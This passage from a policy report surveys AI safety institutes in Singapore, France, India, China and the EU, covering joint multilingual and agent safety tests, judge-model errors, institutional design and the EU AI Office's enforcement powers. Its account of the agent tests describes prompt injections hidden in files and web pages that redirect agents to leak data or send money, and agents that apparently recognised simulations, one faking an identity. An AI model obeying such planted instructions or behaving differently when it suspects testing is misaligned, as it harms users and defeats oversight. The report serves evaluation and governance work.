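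IMDA gave the centre its new role and remains its partner. According to Singapore AISI's *About Us*, the institute is to "drive Singapore’s AI evaluation and testing work" and help fill gaps in the science of AI safety. Like Australia's institute, it therefore had testing in its remit from the start.

IMDA also has its own testing programme, AI Verify, which IMDA's *About Trust Technologies* describes as a governance testing framework and toolkit. It is mainly for companies checking their own AI systems. A bank could use it to examine a customer chatbot and document how the bank manages the risks. IMDA and a related foundation also run the Global AI Assurance Pilot, which brings together specialist testing firms and companies that already use generative AI, according to GovInsider's *Singapore introduces three new AI governance initiatives*.

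Singapore's institute can therefore leave most of the work of advising companies to others and concentrate on how to test the underlying models. It still shares tools with them, and ran its part of the joint exercises on Moonshot, an open-source testing toolkit from the AI Verify Foundation.

Singapore has also tried to influence what other researchers study. In April 2025 it hosted a conference that produced the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities for building trustworthy AI, assessing its risks and controlling it once it is in use. The list does not commit anyone to fund or carry out the research.

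### A pilot with easy questions

American, British and Singaporean experts ran the first joint exercise in October and November 2024. They tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. The model answered school-level maths problems, questions about short texts and general-knowledge questions in 14 languages. All the questions had known answers, so the testers did not have to decide what counted as harmful.

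The International Network of AI Safety Institutes acknowledged that the maths and reading tests were probably too easy to distinguish between good models, but used them to learn how to run a test jointly. The experts met every week and recorded their choices. These choices matter because two teams can give a model the same questions and get different scores, for example if one accepts "12 apples" as an answer and the other accepts only "12".

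Adan and colleagues report that the American team ran the test in 14 languages and found that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba and Swahili. The next exercise examined whether a model's safeguards were also weaker in languages other than English.

### The same prompts in ten languages

Singapore and Japan led this exercise, and Britain led a parallel one on cybersecurity. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes published a summary, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), in time for a meeting in Paris that February. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe the language tests in detail in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

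The testers chose two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B. They assembled 699 prompts, of which 251 were meant to trick a model into ignoring its instructions. Another 148 concerned private information, and 100 each covered intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. The institutes translated all or part of this set into Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu, producing more than 6,000 new prompts.

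Singapore put the prompts to both models in all ten languages, including English. A third model, the judge, labelled each reply as acceptable or not, and separately as a refusal or not, because a model can give a harmless answer without refusing. People who knew the language scored the same replies, and where their scores differed from the judge's, the published safety results used the human scores.

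On average, one model gave acceptable replies 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%. The report does not identify which was Mistral and which was Gemma, so the scores would be little help to a company choosing between them. Both models were usually somewhat less safe in other languages than in English, but the gap was no more than about 10 to 15%. On privacy, however, English replies did worse than those in several other languages.

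Attempts to trick the models were the most successful, though the average combines some very different results. In Japan's own test, such attacks worked on one model 26.3% of the time in English and 63.7% in Japanese, and on the other 23% and 33%. A developer that tested only in English would have missed much of this weakness.

The results for some languages are harder to interpret. When Singapore tested the models with Cantonese prompts, one answered entirely in English half the time and in Mandarin another 42% of the time. Some replies in Telugu were so incoherent that they counted as harmless. A model may look safe only because it cannot understand a request for criminal advice, and it may become more dangerous as its Telugu improves.

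Translation could also change what a prompt tested. One prompt asked the models to forge handwriting, but the Malay version used a more neutral word for "copy". Another used T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* to test whether the models would help with copyright infringement. The Canadian team, which had translated the Cantonese prompts and scored the replies, pointed out that the poem had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016, so asking for the full text there is legal.

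### A neighbour with unlicensed guns

A small difference between two replies can matter, as with a prompt in the Farsi test that asked how to respond to a neighbour who was making firearms without a licence. The Canadian team, which was responsible for Farsi, translated its prompts with Microsoft's software and had a native speaker check them. Singapore then ran the English and Farsi versions.

The English reply told the user to avoid direct contact with the neighbour and report the matter to the authorities. The Farsi reply was similar in many ways but advised the user to talk to the neighbour directly, which might mean confronting an armed criminal alone.

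The judge model rated the Farsi reply acceptable, but the Canadian annotator rated it unacceptable. The judge may have missed the problem because the reply contained no instructions for making a gun and sounded responsible overall. An evaluator had to think about what would happen if somebody followed the advice to notice the danger.

The two models gave 496 replies in Farsi. In 21 cases the English reply was acceptable but the Farsi one was not, usually because an otherwise safe answer contained an unsafe detail. The judge passed these Farsi replies too. In one, a model refused to reveal defence ministry secrets but ended by recommending apps such as Telegram for communicating such information.

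The automated judge could also be too strict. One prompt was for a ballad about a gunslinger who defends his town with illegal ammunition. The judge flagged the Farsi reply, whose hero had an Afghan name, for implicitly endorsing illegal weapons, but did not do the same for the English reply, whose hero was called Caleb. Vij and colleagues present this as an example of possible bias in automatic scoring.

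Across all languages, the judge and the humans most often disagreed about replies that began with a warning and then gave harmful help. The judge tended to count the warning as sufficient. The overall rate of disagreement was highest in Japanese, at 18.9%, followed by Telugu, at 15%. It exceeded 5% in six of the ten languages.

Even these figures understate the problem, because most replies were safe and easy to score. The Japanese team published a more useful breakdown of 400 replies from one model. Its annotators found 81 of them unacceptable, but the judge caught only 41. The judge therefore disagreed with the annotators on only 10% of all replies but missed almost half of the unsafe ones. It also missed 19 of the other model's 30 unacceptable replies. It never rejected a reply that the annotators had accepted, so only its approvals were unreliable.

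The human scores also have weaknesses. Only one person annotated the Farsi replies. Four Korean reviewers often disagreed with each other, and some changed their minds when they saw a reply again. The Japanese team noted that annotators could see which model had written a reply and what the judge had decided, which might have influenced them. If it did, the true disagreement between humans and the judge was probably larger than measured.

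### When a model can act

The exercise published in July 2025 tested AI agents. An agent that agrees to help with fraud may be able to send the emails and move the money itself, rather than just produce text as a chatbot would. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *International Joint Testing Exercise* that Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those on cybersecurity. The United States did not take part.

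For the tests on fraud and leaks, the institutes prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages. They dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi. They gave the agents simulated tools, so a bank transfer in the test moved no real money. The testers recorded every step an agent took and the reasons it gave, because an agent may do something harmful before giving a harmless final answer.

Some tasks were openly criminal, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused outright. In other tasks the user asked for something harmless, but a file or web page contained a hidden instruction to send private data or money to a stranger. Other tasks tested ordinary care. For example, a user might ask the agent to post messages from a file without noticing that one contained a password.

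The institutes tested a large closed model and a smaller open-weight one, again without naming them. Human annotators gave the large model an average pass rate of about 46% and the small one about 23%. In each model's best language, the rates were 57% and 35%. Overall, the models did only slightly better in English than in other languages, and the smaller model did no better.

The pass rate mixes safety with competence. An agent failed if it behaved dangerously, but also if it refused a harmless task or could not use the tools. In English, for example, about 30% of the harmless tasks failed because the agent could not carry them out. A government would need separate figures to judge how dangerous an agent was.

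Seah and colleagues suggest that agents may be harder to make safe than chatbots, since even the best pass rates in the agent tests were below the score for the worst category in the earlier language tests. This is plausible, but the comparison is weak evidence because the two exercises used different models and tasks. The testers also warned that a difference of two percentage points represented only about three tasks.

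The exercise gives better evidence about automatic scoring. The verdicts of two judge models differed from those of the human annotators in 15 to 41% of cases, depending on the language and the judge. In one task, a user told the agent to transfer money from stolen accounts to a personal one. The human annotators recognised this as a crime, but the judge models classified it as a harmless request. In another, a judge model classified the response as an outright refusal, even though its own output described the agent starting the task.

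Some agents also seemed to recognise that they were in a simulation, and the annotators noticed at least seven such cases in English. One agent created a false identity and used it to apply for a US social security number, while warning that people should use such simulations responsibly. An agent might refuse the same request if it believed the application was real, or it might behave well only when it suspects a test. More realistic tools would reduce this uncertainty, but they would take longer to build.

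### Which test settings matter

The cybersecurity part of the exercise examined how much the testers' choices affect the results. Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran two open-weight models on Cybench, a set of 40 professional-level hacking puzzles, and Intercode, a set of 79 that proved much easier. The United States did not take part, but the testers used a version of Cybench that the US Center had prepared.

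The testers gave each model ten attempts at every task and changed one setting at a time. The choice of puzzles affected the success rate most. Changing the agent's instructions or taking away one of its tools made no significant difference. Temperature, a setting that controls how varied a model's output is, affected one model but not the other.

The testers also varied the number of tokens (words or parts of words) a model could process before they stopped it. One model reached the limit of 2.5 million tokens in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench. Doubling the limit hardly improved its results, because the model kept working without getting closer to a solution. A more capable model might make better use of the extra tokens, so institutes would have to repeat this check as models improve.

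Repeated attempts proved more useful. One model solved 49% of the Intercode tasks in some attempts but not in others, and the other model did so for 57%, so a single attempt could easily have been misleading. After about five attempts, further ones added little certainty to the overall score. By stopping there, an institute with a small computing budget could test twice as many models for the same money. The variation between attempts also casts some doubt on the main results for fraud and leaks, which came from a single run in each language.

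### Who runs the tests

After the language tests, the institutes made modest improvements to their next exercise, each in response to a fault they had found in their own work. They used two judge models instead of one, kept the judges' verdicts off the annotators' main scoring sheet, and recorded whether each reply was coherent and in the right language. They also published the prompts from the language tests, which lets others repeat them. But developers can now train their models on those prompts, which may inflate later scores.

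Some members did more of the work than others. Adan and colleagues used the published reports to record what each member did. Singapore and Britain ran models in all three exercises, Australia in two, and Japan, France, South Korea, the United States and the EU's AI Office in one each. Canada and Kenya have no documented runs, though the reports may leave out some of the smaller members' work.

Canada's record fits its reliance on outside researchers, who translated prompts and analysed replies for it. Kenya's is more surprising because its role in designing the tests grew. In the language exercise, Kenya scored and analysed replies in Kiswahili. For the agent tests, it wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring guides. Adan and colleagues argue that Kenya gained a say in the content of the tests but not the means to repeat them.

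They recommend that members get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of an exercise. This would make the exercises slower and less uniform, since each new team would have to learn the software. But members would learn more than they do from translating, and local testers are well placed to find the judges' mistakes. In the agent tests, the judges disagreed with humans most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Most Telugu and Hindi speakers live in India, which does not belong to the Network.

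### Too late for a release decision

None of these exercises was a check on whether a company should release a model. Google released Gemma 2 in June 2024, and the Network published its first results from the language tests about seven months later. By then, anyone could already have downloaded the model, and Google could not have recalled those copies even if the testers had found a serious danger.

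The institutes said that they ran the joint tests to learn how to test models reliably, and that the results were not their main focus. It would therefore be unfair to criticise the tests for failing to stop a release. But taking part does not prove that a government could examine a new model in the weeks before launch, especially if its staff only translated prompts or scored replies.

The Network has also slowed since its first year. Adan and colleagues looked for joint exercises published up to October 2026 and found none after July 2025. Models have improved much since then, so the old scores are now weak evidence about the systems people use.

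The methods have lasted better. If a developer offered Singapore an unreleased model, the institute could start with tested software, thousands of prompts and a list of mistakes to avoid. It would still need people to read the replies, because judge models missed many of the unsafe ones in its own exercises. With about a dozen staff, it would probably have to limit its tests to a few languages and risks, or ask the developer for permission to share the replies with other institutes.

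## France, India and China: institutes assembled from existing bodies

France, India and China each divided the role of AI safety institute among several existing organisations, whereas Singapore gave it to one research centre. India announced its institute on 30 January 2025 and France followed a day later. China presented its own on 11 February, during the AI Action Summit in Paris. The summit probably hurried all three, since an institute gave a government something to show there and a body to represent it.

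*How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) puts Canada in the same group because it also relies on a network of existing institutions. The paper also notes that France and India did not discuss the possibility that advanced AI might be hard to control when they announced their institutes. The Chinese body gave such catastrophic risks a prominent place, but it was the least equipped of the three to test for them.

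### France: four members and two supervisors

The French institute, INESIA, has four members. ANSSI is the national cybersecurity agency, and Inria is the national research institute for computer science. LNE, the national metrology laboratory, measures and tests products. PEReN is a government unit whose experts help regulators examine digital services. According to LNE (2025), two government bodies lead the institute: the General Secretariat for Defence and National Security (SGDSN) and the Directorate General for Enterprise (DGE), which supports French business.

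These supervisors have different interests. If the institute found a serious weakness in a French company's model, the SGDSN would want to know who could exploit it, while the DGE would also worry about the company's sales. Joint supervision may balance these concerns, but it could also slow a decision to publish the finding.

The government set up the institute without creating a new legal structure, according to Campus France. The institute therefore has no statutory basis of its own and relies on its members to employ researchers, buy computers and sign contracts. The Comité interministériel de l'Intelligence artificielle's *Faire de France une puissance de l'IA* (2025) calls it a first in Europe, although Britain had announced its own institute more than a year earlier.

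The members brought a lot of experience. LNE had worked on measuring AI for over 15 years and had carried out more than 1,500 evaluations of language, image and robotics systems. Few other institutes started with anything comparable. However, many of those tests must predate today's chatbots, and testing how accurately a system recognises speech is quite different from testing whether it can help someone make a weapon.

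The members could also work together without the institute. In February 2025 all four contributed to ANSSI's *Développer la confiance dans l’IA à travers une approche par les risques* (2025), an analysis of the cybersecurity risks of AI. The data protection authority and the defence ministry's AI agency also took part, and foreign agencies, including Germany's and Canada's, signed the English version. ANSSI led the work and published it in its own name. The institute was only days old, so the analysis is better evidence of the members' abilities than of the institute's contribution.

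### Eleven French projects

The institute had no detailed public programme in its first year. Its roadmap for 2026 and 2027, described in LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA*, contains eleven projects, four of which support regulation.

One of the French institute's tasks is to supply evaluation tools to the French regulators that enforce the AI Act, the European Union's AI law. France had designated at least 16 of them the previous September. A regulator with expertise in medical devices or banking may have nobody who can test a language model, and 16 separate testing teams would compete for the same few experts. With shared tools, regulators could use the institute's work and act on what they find. Japan has promised its institute a similar way to influence decisions but has not yet set it up.

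ANSSI and PEReN, with help from Viginum, the service that monitors foreign interference online, are to build an open-source reference library for testing detectors of AI-generated text, images, sound and video. A detector's measured accuracy depends on which fakes it is tested on, so testers need to use the same material for every detector to compare them fairly. They will have to update the material often, because a detector that recognises last year's fakes may miss those from a new generator.

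ANSSI also leads SEPIA, a project on the security of AI products that began in 2025. It involves Inria, LNE, the defence ministry's AI agency and the laboratories that already evaluate security products. They are listing known attacks on AI systems and the defences against them. They will then develop evaluations and penetration tests (attempts to break into a system) for outside auditors to carry out. The French state can concentrate on writing the procedure and checking the auditors, without hiring a large testing staff. The director of South Korea's institute wants specialist companies to play a similar role, but ANSSI is further along because it already works with such laboratories on other products.

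The last of the four is more modest and consists of quarterly meetings at which the DGE will tell the members about changes in how the AI Act is applied.

Three other projects deal with the gravest risks, AI agents and France's place in the International Network. LeMagIT slightly overstates the case when it writes that outsiders generally have to accept developers' own assessments of offensive cyberattacks and nuclear, biological and chemical threats, since the British institute tests for these risks too. But the institute keeps much of its research private, so France would still gain from having its own results.

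To prepare for the gravest risks, France plans to identify the most relevant research, list and assess ways of reducing the risks, and assemble test data. This is sensible, but an institute that already had working tests for these risks would not need to do most of it, so France was probably still some way behind Britain in this field in early 2026. It did have some experience with agents and language models from the Network's joint exercises, and it ran the models itself in one of them.

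### Access, money and a German partner

Inria's chief executive, Bruno Sportisse, discussed access to models in Alliancy's *L'Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l'urgence*, published in late 2026. He thinks France needs its own criteria and private benchmarks to give developers a reason to talk to its evaluators. The argument makes sense, because outsiders can tell a developer little by running a public benchmark. The developer can run it too, and its model may have seen the questions in training. A good private test may reveal a fault the developer has missed.

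Sportisse also believes that evaluation will remain utopian if developers refuse to share information such as a model's trained parameters, or weights. Taken literally, this goes too far, because testers can learn a lot by questioning a closed model. With the weights, they can also, for example, retrain a copy to remove its refusals and then measure what it can do. He hopes for "more intimate" relations with developers, which suggests that France does not yet have all the access it wants.

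Inria also has its own money for this work. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026) describes a €13.5 million research programme to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems. The sum is larger than the US Center's annual appropriation, but it funds an Inria programme and is not INESIA's budget. Inria's researchers may well use the results in their work for the institute. Separating the two kinds of spending is a common difficulty with networks, because a member can fund work on the same subject for its own reasons.

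On 17 July 2026 the French and German governments agreed in Bonn to cooperate more closely on evaluating the most advanced models. Alliancy's *La France et l'Allemagne coordonnent l'évaluation des modèles d'IA* names the German AI Safety and Security Institute as one of the bodies involved. The two governments want Europe to be able to evaluate models itself rather than rely on private laboratories or foreign authorities, and to strengthen the expertise available to the EU's AI Office. Their declaration gave no details of projects or money.

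Alliancy called INESIA the "future" institute almost 18 months after its announcement. This was probably a mistake, and an easy one to make because INESIA has no legal structure.

### India: a central office and its partners

By December 2024, the Indian government had consulted companies, academics, civil society and international bodies about how its planned institute should work, according to a parliamentary reply in Rajya Sabha (2024). In *India's AI Safety Institute*, Jameela Sahiba (2024) of The Dialogue, an Indian think tank, expected the institute to become part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's national AI programme.

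The launch text from the Office of the Principal Scientific Adviser places the institute under the Mission's Safe and Trusted AI pillar. The Mission will "incubate" the institute, which therefore depends on a government programme for its existence for now. The institute's main task is research that uses Indian data and takes account of the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity.

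Caste bias and performance in Indian languages are good subjects for an Indian institute to test. A test written in America may cover racial stereotypes but not caste. In the Network's joint tests of agents, automated judges were especially unreliable in Telugu and Hindi, and India could find people to check the replies more easily than Singapore can. The institute could do most of this work on chatbots already on sale, without a developer's permission.

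The government chose what it calls a hub-and-spoke model, in which a central office works through universities, companies and other partners. According to IndiaAI's call for partners, each will set up a dedicated "cell", and the institute will divide the technical work among the cells based on the partners' expertise and the support they offer. It can reassign the work as needs change. Applications closed on 9 June 2025, according to fundsforNGOs, more than four months after the announcement.

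On paper, this gives the Indian institute more control over its cells than Canada has over the academics it funds, who mostly propose their own projects. To test whether chatbots give safe medical advice in Tamil, for example, the institute could ask one cell to write and translate the questions and another, at a medical college, to judge the answers. But the central office would need people who could make both cells use the same version of the model and the same scoring rules. Otherwise, it might receive two good reports that couldn't be combined.

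The cells would also belong to their own institutions, so the institute could find it hard to insist that they test a new model urgently, especially if the result would not make a publishable paper. Canada's institute could have the same difficulty with its grant-funded researchers.

### Research projects older than the institute

India's government had chosen eight projects for the institute's research programme by December 2024, before the institute started. The projects came under the Safe and Trusted AI pillar. One was on machine unlearning, which removes the effect of certain data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. This could help when a model has learned private information. Others dealt with bias, privacy, artificial training data and ways of explaining a model's decisions. The projects on governance testing and tools for auditing algorithms come closest to a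 safety institute's usual work.

The government opened a second round on 10 December 2024, seven weeks before it announced the institute. Universities, start-ups, research organisations and civil society sent more than 400 proposals, and a committee chose five. Press Information Bureau (2025) announced the selection in October 2025 and said the projects would combine resilience testing and bias audits. The number of proposals suggests that many Indian organisations want to do this work, and the institute may find good partners among those the committee turned down.

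The Safe and Trusted AI pillar has reportedly been allocated ₹20.46 crore, a little over US$2 million, but the figure is unconfirmed. The pillar also covers these research projects, so the institute's own share would be smaller. The money would pay for more staff in India than in America, where salaries are higher, but it could not pay for much testing of large models.

India's binding rules are separate from its institute. The government magazine New India Samachar (2026) points to the IT Rules of 2021, which require social media platforms to remove misinformation and deepfakes promptly and make them liable if they do not. The institute could help by measuring how well deepfake detectors work, but its remit is research and cooperation, not enforcement. In March 2026, more than a year after the institute's launch, the magazine described it as "working to build AI safety, security, and trust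 among diverse stakeholders", which could describe almost any public programme on AI.

### China: a counterpart for foreign institutes

China had many AI safety researchers in 2024 but no national institute. When the International Network first met in San Francisco that November, some Chinese experts joined individual meetings, but China was not a member. DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists possible reasons, including slow bureaucracy, the organisers' preference for like-minded countries, and Chinese fears of announcing an institute and then not being invited. Nobody outside the governments involved seems to know which of these explanations is correct.

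Several groups had wanted to become China's institute. New bodies opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a Chinese institute, according to Singer and colleagues. The solution was the China AI Safety and Development Association, which has eight founding members:

- Tsinghua University
- Peking University
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences, through its Institute of Automation
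- CAICT, a government think tank for information and communications technology
- the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory
- BAAI, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence
- CCID, a centre for industrial development under the industry ministry
- the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute

Singer and colleagues argue that a coalition spared the government from picking a winner. The new institute in Beijing is not a member, although its director, Zeng Yi, is one of the association's listed experts. CCID is a member despite having little connection with AI. It already supports more than twenty industry bodies, so it may be there to provide administration or to advocate for the industry's growth.

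The association's relation to the state is unclear. Fu Ying, a former deputy foreign minister and its best-known spokesperson, has said it began with government support. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* adds that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, the powerful economic planning agency, confirmed the government's backing. The association can speak for China with some authority, but this backing does not make it a government office, and a foreign official would find it hard to tell whether its proposals committed anyone in Beijing.

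In June 2025, Singer and colleagues found no sign that the association had its own staff, research teams or budget. Its address and telephone number were at Tsinghua. The same three people repeated these findings in AI Frontiers later that year, so that article is not independent confirmation. In July 2026, three Tsinghua institutes and another organisation co-hosted the association's evening meeting in Shanghai. This suggests that it still depended on its members for much of its work, though it could have hired a small staff by then.

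The Chinese institute's website also suggests that its main purpose is to meet foreign institutes rather than advise Chinese developers. The site was only in English when Singer and colleagues examined it. The institute's English name puts safety before development, the reverse of the order in its Chinese name.

The association held its first event during the Paris summit. The organisers' account, the Institute for AI International Governance's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), gives the theme as "Progress in AI Technology and Its Application". The association also presented a document there that went much further on safety, calling for scientific agreement on risks and red lines, and for early warning thresholds for AI that might cause a catastrophe. It proposed the United Nations as the main forum, with AI safety institutes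 exchanging good practice.

At the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, the association hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap*. The head of a large state-affiliated think tank warned there that AI could help people misuse chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. A year later, more than 70 people attended the association's closed evening meeting at the same conference. They included members of delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea and India, according to the organisers' account in the Institute for AI International Governance's *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026).

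China therefore has a body that foreigners can meet, but no seat in the Network. Relations with the United States are a further obstacle to cooperation. In March 2025 the American government put BAAI on its Entity List, which restricts trade with the foreign organisations it names. The listing does not forbid discussion, but it may discourage American researchers from technical work with a member of the association. Other countries are less constrained, and Singapore has worked with BAAI on red teaming.

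### What the Chinese members test

CAICT launched a safety benchmark in April 2024, ten months before the association existed. In July 2025 it published ratings of how safely 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu handled computer code. It rated two models high risk, nine medium and three low, and put one in its safest category. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* points out that CAICT anonymises most of its results. A software company might therefore learn that some Chinese models are risky but not which ones.

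For its 2026 round, CAICT invited companies to register their models. It planned to test the models in June and July, issue certificates and publicise the results. The certificates give companies a reason to take part even though the law doesn't require it. But a company that expects a bad result can stay away, so the models that most need testing may not be tested.

The Chinese term for "safety" also means "security". CAICT and the company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning processes of DeepSeek's R1 model involved sensitive categories of content. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to run evaluations that focus mainly on politically sensitive material. A model may pass such a test by avoiding forbidden subjects and still help with a cyberattack. A foreign institute using Chinese results would have to check what each test measured.

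Some tests would matter in any country. Researchers at Peking University found that the phrase "the distance between two paths in a tree" could make R1 reason endlessly. An attacker could use this to tie up the computers of a company that offered the model to customers.

The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has come closest to British-style evaluation. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation, published a framework for managing the most serious risks and an analysis of Chinese and foreign models. The work covered subjects including deception and help with dangerous weapons. The laboratory's researchers used Inspect, the British institute's evaluation software, which should make it easier for others to repeat the tests. AI Frontiers considers this a significant advance but still finds Chinese work in the field far less mature than British and American work.

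These tests do not automatically lead to a decision about a model. According to ChinAI, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said in an interview that Chinese regulation of frontier AI does not require regular red teaming and depends mainly on ethical conduct by researchers and prompt reports to the government. In December 2024, 17 companies signed voluntary safety commitments that CAICT's industry alliance had drawn up, and in 2025 the association presented a slightly expanded version as part of its own work. DeepSeek, which had signed the earlier version, was missing from the new one. AI Frontiers reports that none of the Chinese companies that had signed similar international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them.

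The association's members may have more influence in private. Xue Lan of Tsinghua advises China's State Council, and in April 2025 the Communist Party's leaders called for systems to monitor AI, warn of risks and respond to emergencies. Singer and colleagues think the association's experts may have helped to shape that call. If so, they used connections that most of them already had.

### What a network can do quickly, and what it cannot

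All three governments set up an institute without passing a law or recruiting a large staff. They announced the institutes quickly, but the work that followed was slower. France took a year to produce its roadmap, and India was still looking for partners in the summer. A new organisation with enough government money from the start might have begun testing almost as quickly.

The better argument for a network is that it can use people a new institute could not hire. Many of LNE's engineers and ANSSI's security specialists would not want to leave their current colleagues and equipment. They also know how to turn a research method into a test that an ordinary auditor can carry out, a skill universities do not always have. Of the three countries, France has made the most of this, because the members of its network are public bodies that already tested products or helped regulators.

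The financial saving is harder to judge. A network looks cheaper than it is because its members go on paying their staff, and any time an Inria researcher spends on the institute's projects is taken from other work. If the government does not pay for this time, the members have a good reason to send the institute work they would have done anyway.

This makes it difficult to say what the institutes have achieved. LNE's 1,500 evaluations, India's first eight projects and CAICT's benchmark all predate the institutes. Japan's institute made its own contribution similarly hard to identify by publishing its partners' work under its own name. It is fairer to judge the institutes by work that their members would probably not have done alone. In France this might be the shared tools for 16 regulators, and in India the dedicated cells, if they produce results. In China it is mainly the meetings with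 foreigners.

A network is weakest when it has to decide quickly. Suppose an American developer offers France three weeks with an unreleased model. ANSSI could test whether it helps with cyberattacks, and LNE could measure its reliability. But the developer would want to know who had signed the confidentiality agreement, whose computers held the model and who would be responsible if it leaked. The four members might have different security rules, a problem Japan's institute has described. And if ANSSI found the model dangerous while LNE was satisfied, the SGDSN and the DGE would have to agree on what to tell the developer before the three weeks were over.

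Institutes assembled from existing bodies can settle some responsibilities in advance. The French roadmap already names the members responsible for several projects, and India's institute can assign work to particular cells. A small permanent office could also keep one set of security rules, sign agreements on behalf of all members and decide what to publish. It would need perhaps a dozen people, including some who could check the members' technical work. Setting up such an office would be hardest for the Chinese association, because it would first have to establish whom it answers to.

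Even in a well-organised network, members' other duties compete for staff time. ANSSI protects French government systems and helps victims of serious cyberattacks. If hackers shut down a group of hospitals the same week a new model arrived for testing, ANSSI's specialists would have to help the hospitals first.

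## The EU AI Office: what legal powers add

The AI Office, a department of the European Commission, can demand access to developers' models, whereas the institutes in France, India and China have to ask for it. Since 2 August 2026 the Office has enforced the European Union's AI Act against the providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. It can fine a provider, and in an extreme case the Commission can have a model withdrawn from the European market.

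The EU AI Office is a regulator, which makes it an unusual member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It belongs partly because the EU signed the Seoul statement in 2024 and the network never required members to have an institute. It also belongs because part of the Office does an institute's work. *AI Safety Institutes*, an article published on the OECD's AI policy website around the time of the Seoul summit, predicted that the Office's AI Safety Unit would do similar work to the national institutes, alongside the Office's main job as a regulator. The Office has since tested models with other members in the joint exercise on cybersecurity.

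The safety unit, A3, is one of six units in the AI Office. It deals with systemic risks, the large-scale harms that the most advanced models might cause. tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which relays a report by Politico, lists four: help with chemical, biological or nuclear attacks, loss of control over a model, cyberattacks, and mass manipulation. In the summer of 2025 the unit published a voluntary code of practice that explains how companies can meet their duties. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

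### From a request for documents to a ban

The first power, in Article 91 of the Act, lets the Commission ask a provider for the documents the Act requires it to draw up, and for any other information needed to judge whether the provider is complying. The request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, according to the European Commission's *Article 91*. The AI Office can choose to hold what the Act calls a structured dialogue with the provider first. The Scientific Panel, made up of 60 independent experts who support the Office, can also prompt a request if it gives good reasons.

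Article 92 allows the Office to evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, which brings together the member states. Under the text on ai-act-law.eu, the Office can do this if the documents were not enough to show whether the company complies, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. In a serious case, the Office could therefore start testing without requesting documents first.

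To run the evaluation, the Commission can request access to the model through an API, which lets other software send it questions, or through other technical means, including its source code. The Office can again talk to the company first. MLex reported in *AI developers see how EU Commission could access their models* that draft procedural rules also covered the model's weights and the computers that host it. The British institute cannot require companies to give it any of this access.

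Article 93 lets the Commission require a company to comply with its duties, reduce a risk, restrict the sale of a model, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can order a company to reduce a systemic risk only if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to a serious and substantiated concern. To issue such an order, it therefore needs people who can carry out a convincing evaluation, or at least judge one done by someone else.

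As Christoph (2026) explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, a company may also offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the case without an order. For example, a developer whose agents had escaped from a test might promise to keep future tests off the internet. This would be quicker than a dispute, but somebody would still have to check that the company kept its promise.

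Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million figure only matters for companies with a turnover below €500 million. For Alphabet, 3% would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, for companies that withhold information or refuse access, but tportal applies the full 3% to them too. WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), from an American law firm, also mentions only one maximum. The higher figure is almost certainly right, because Article 101 lists these refusals together with other breaches. If the fine for refusing were much lower, a company might pay it to hide a dangerous result.

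None of these articles requires a company to get the Office's approval before releasing a model, so the Office has to notice a problem and act on it.

### A safety unit of 38 people

Published counts of the safety unit's staff differ slightly. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36 and Politico gives 37. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports a Commission official's figure of 38, which is probably the most reliable because it came with a breakdown. Another 34 of the AI Office's 145 staff worked on regulation and compliance.

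The safety unit is slightly larger than the Japanese institute was in April 2026 and about a fifth the size of the British one. Unlike the British institute, it has a law to enforce, so besides organising tests it has to prepare requests that will withstand scrutiny by a company's lawyers, read the replies and keep track of new models.

Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, an AI safety organisation, told Soares that only about 35 people worked on enforcement and that they should concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. In Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns the Commission not to neglect other risks by spending all its effort on cybersecurity and loss of control because those are in the headlines. Both concerns are reasonable, and a much larger unit would have to choose between them less often.

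Estimates of the staff needed start at about four times the present number. Dagens PS puts the need at more than 150 people. Christoph cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. Pour Demain campaigns for strict enforcement, so it has a reason to recommend a high number, but the British institute already has more staff than that.

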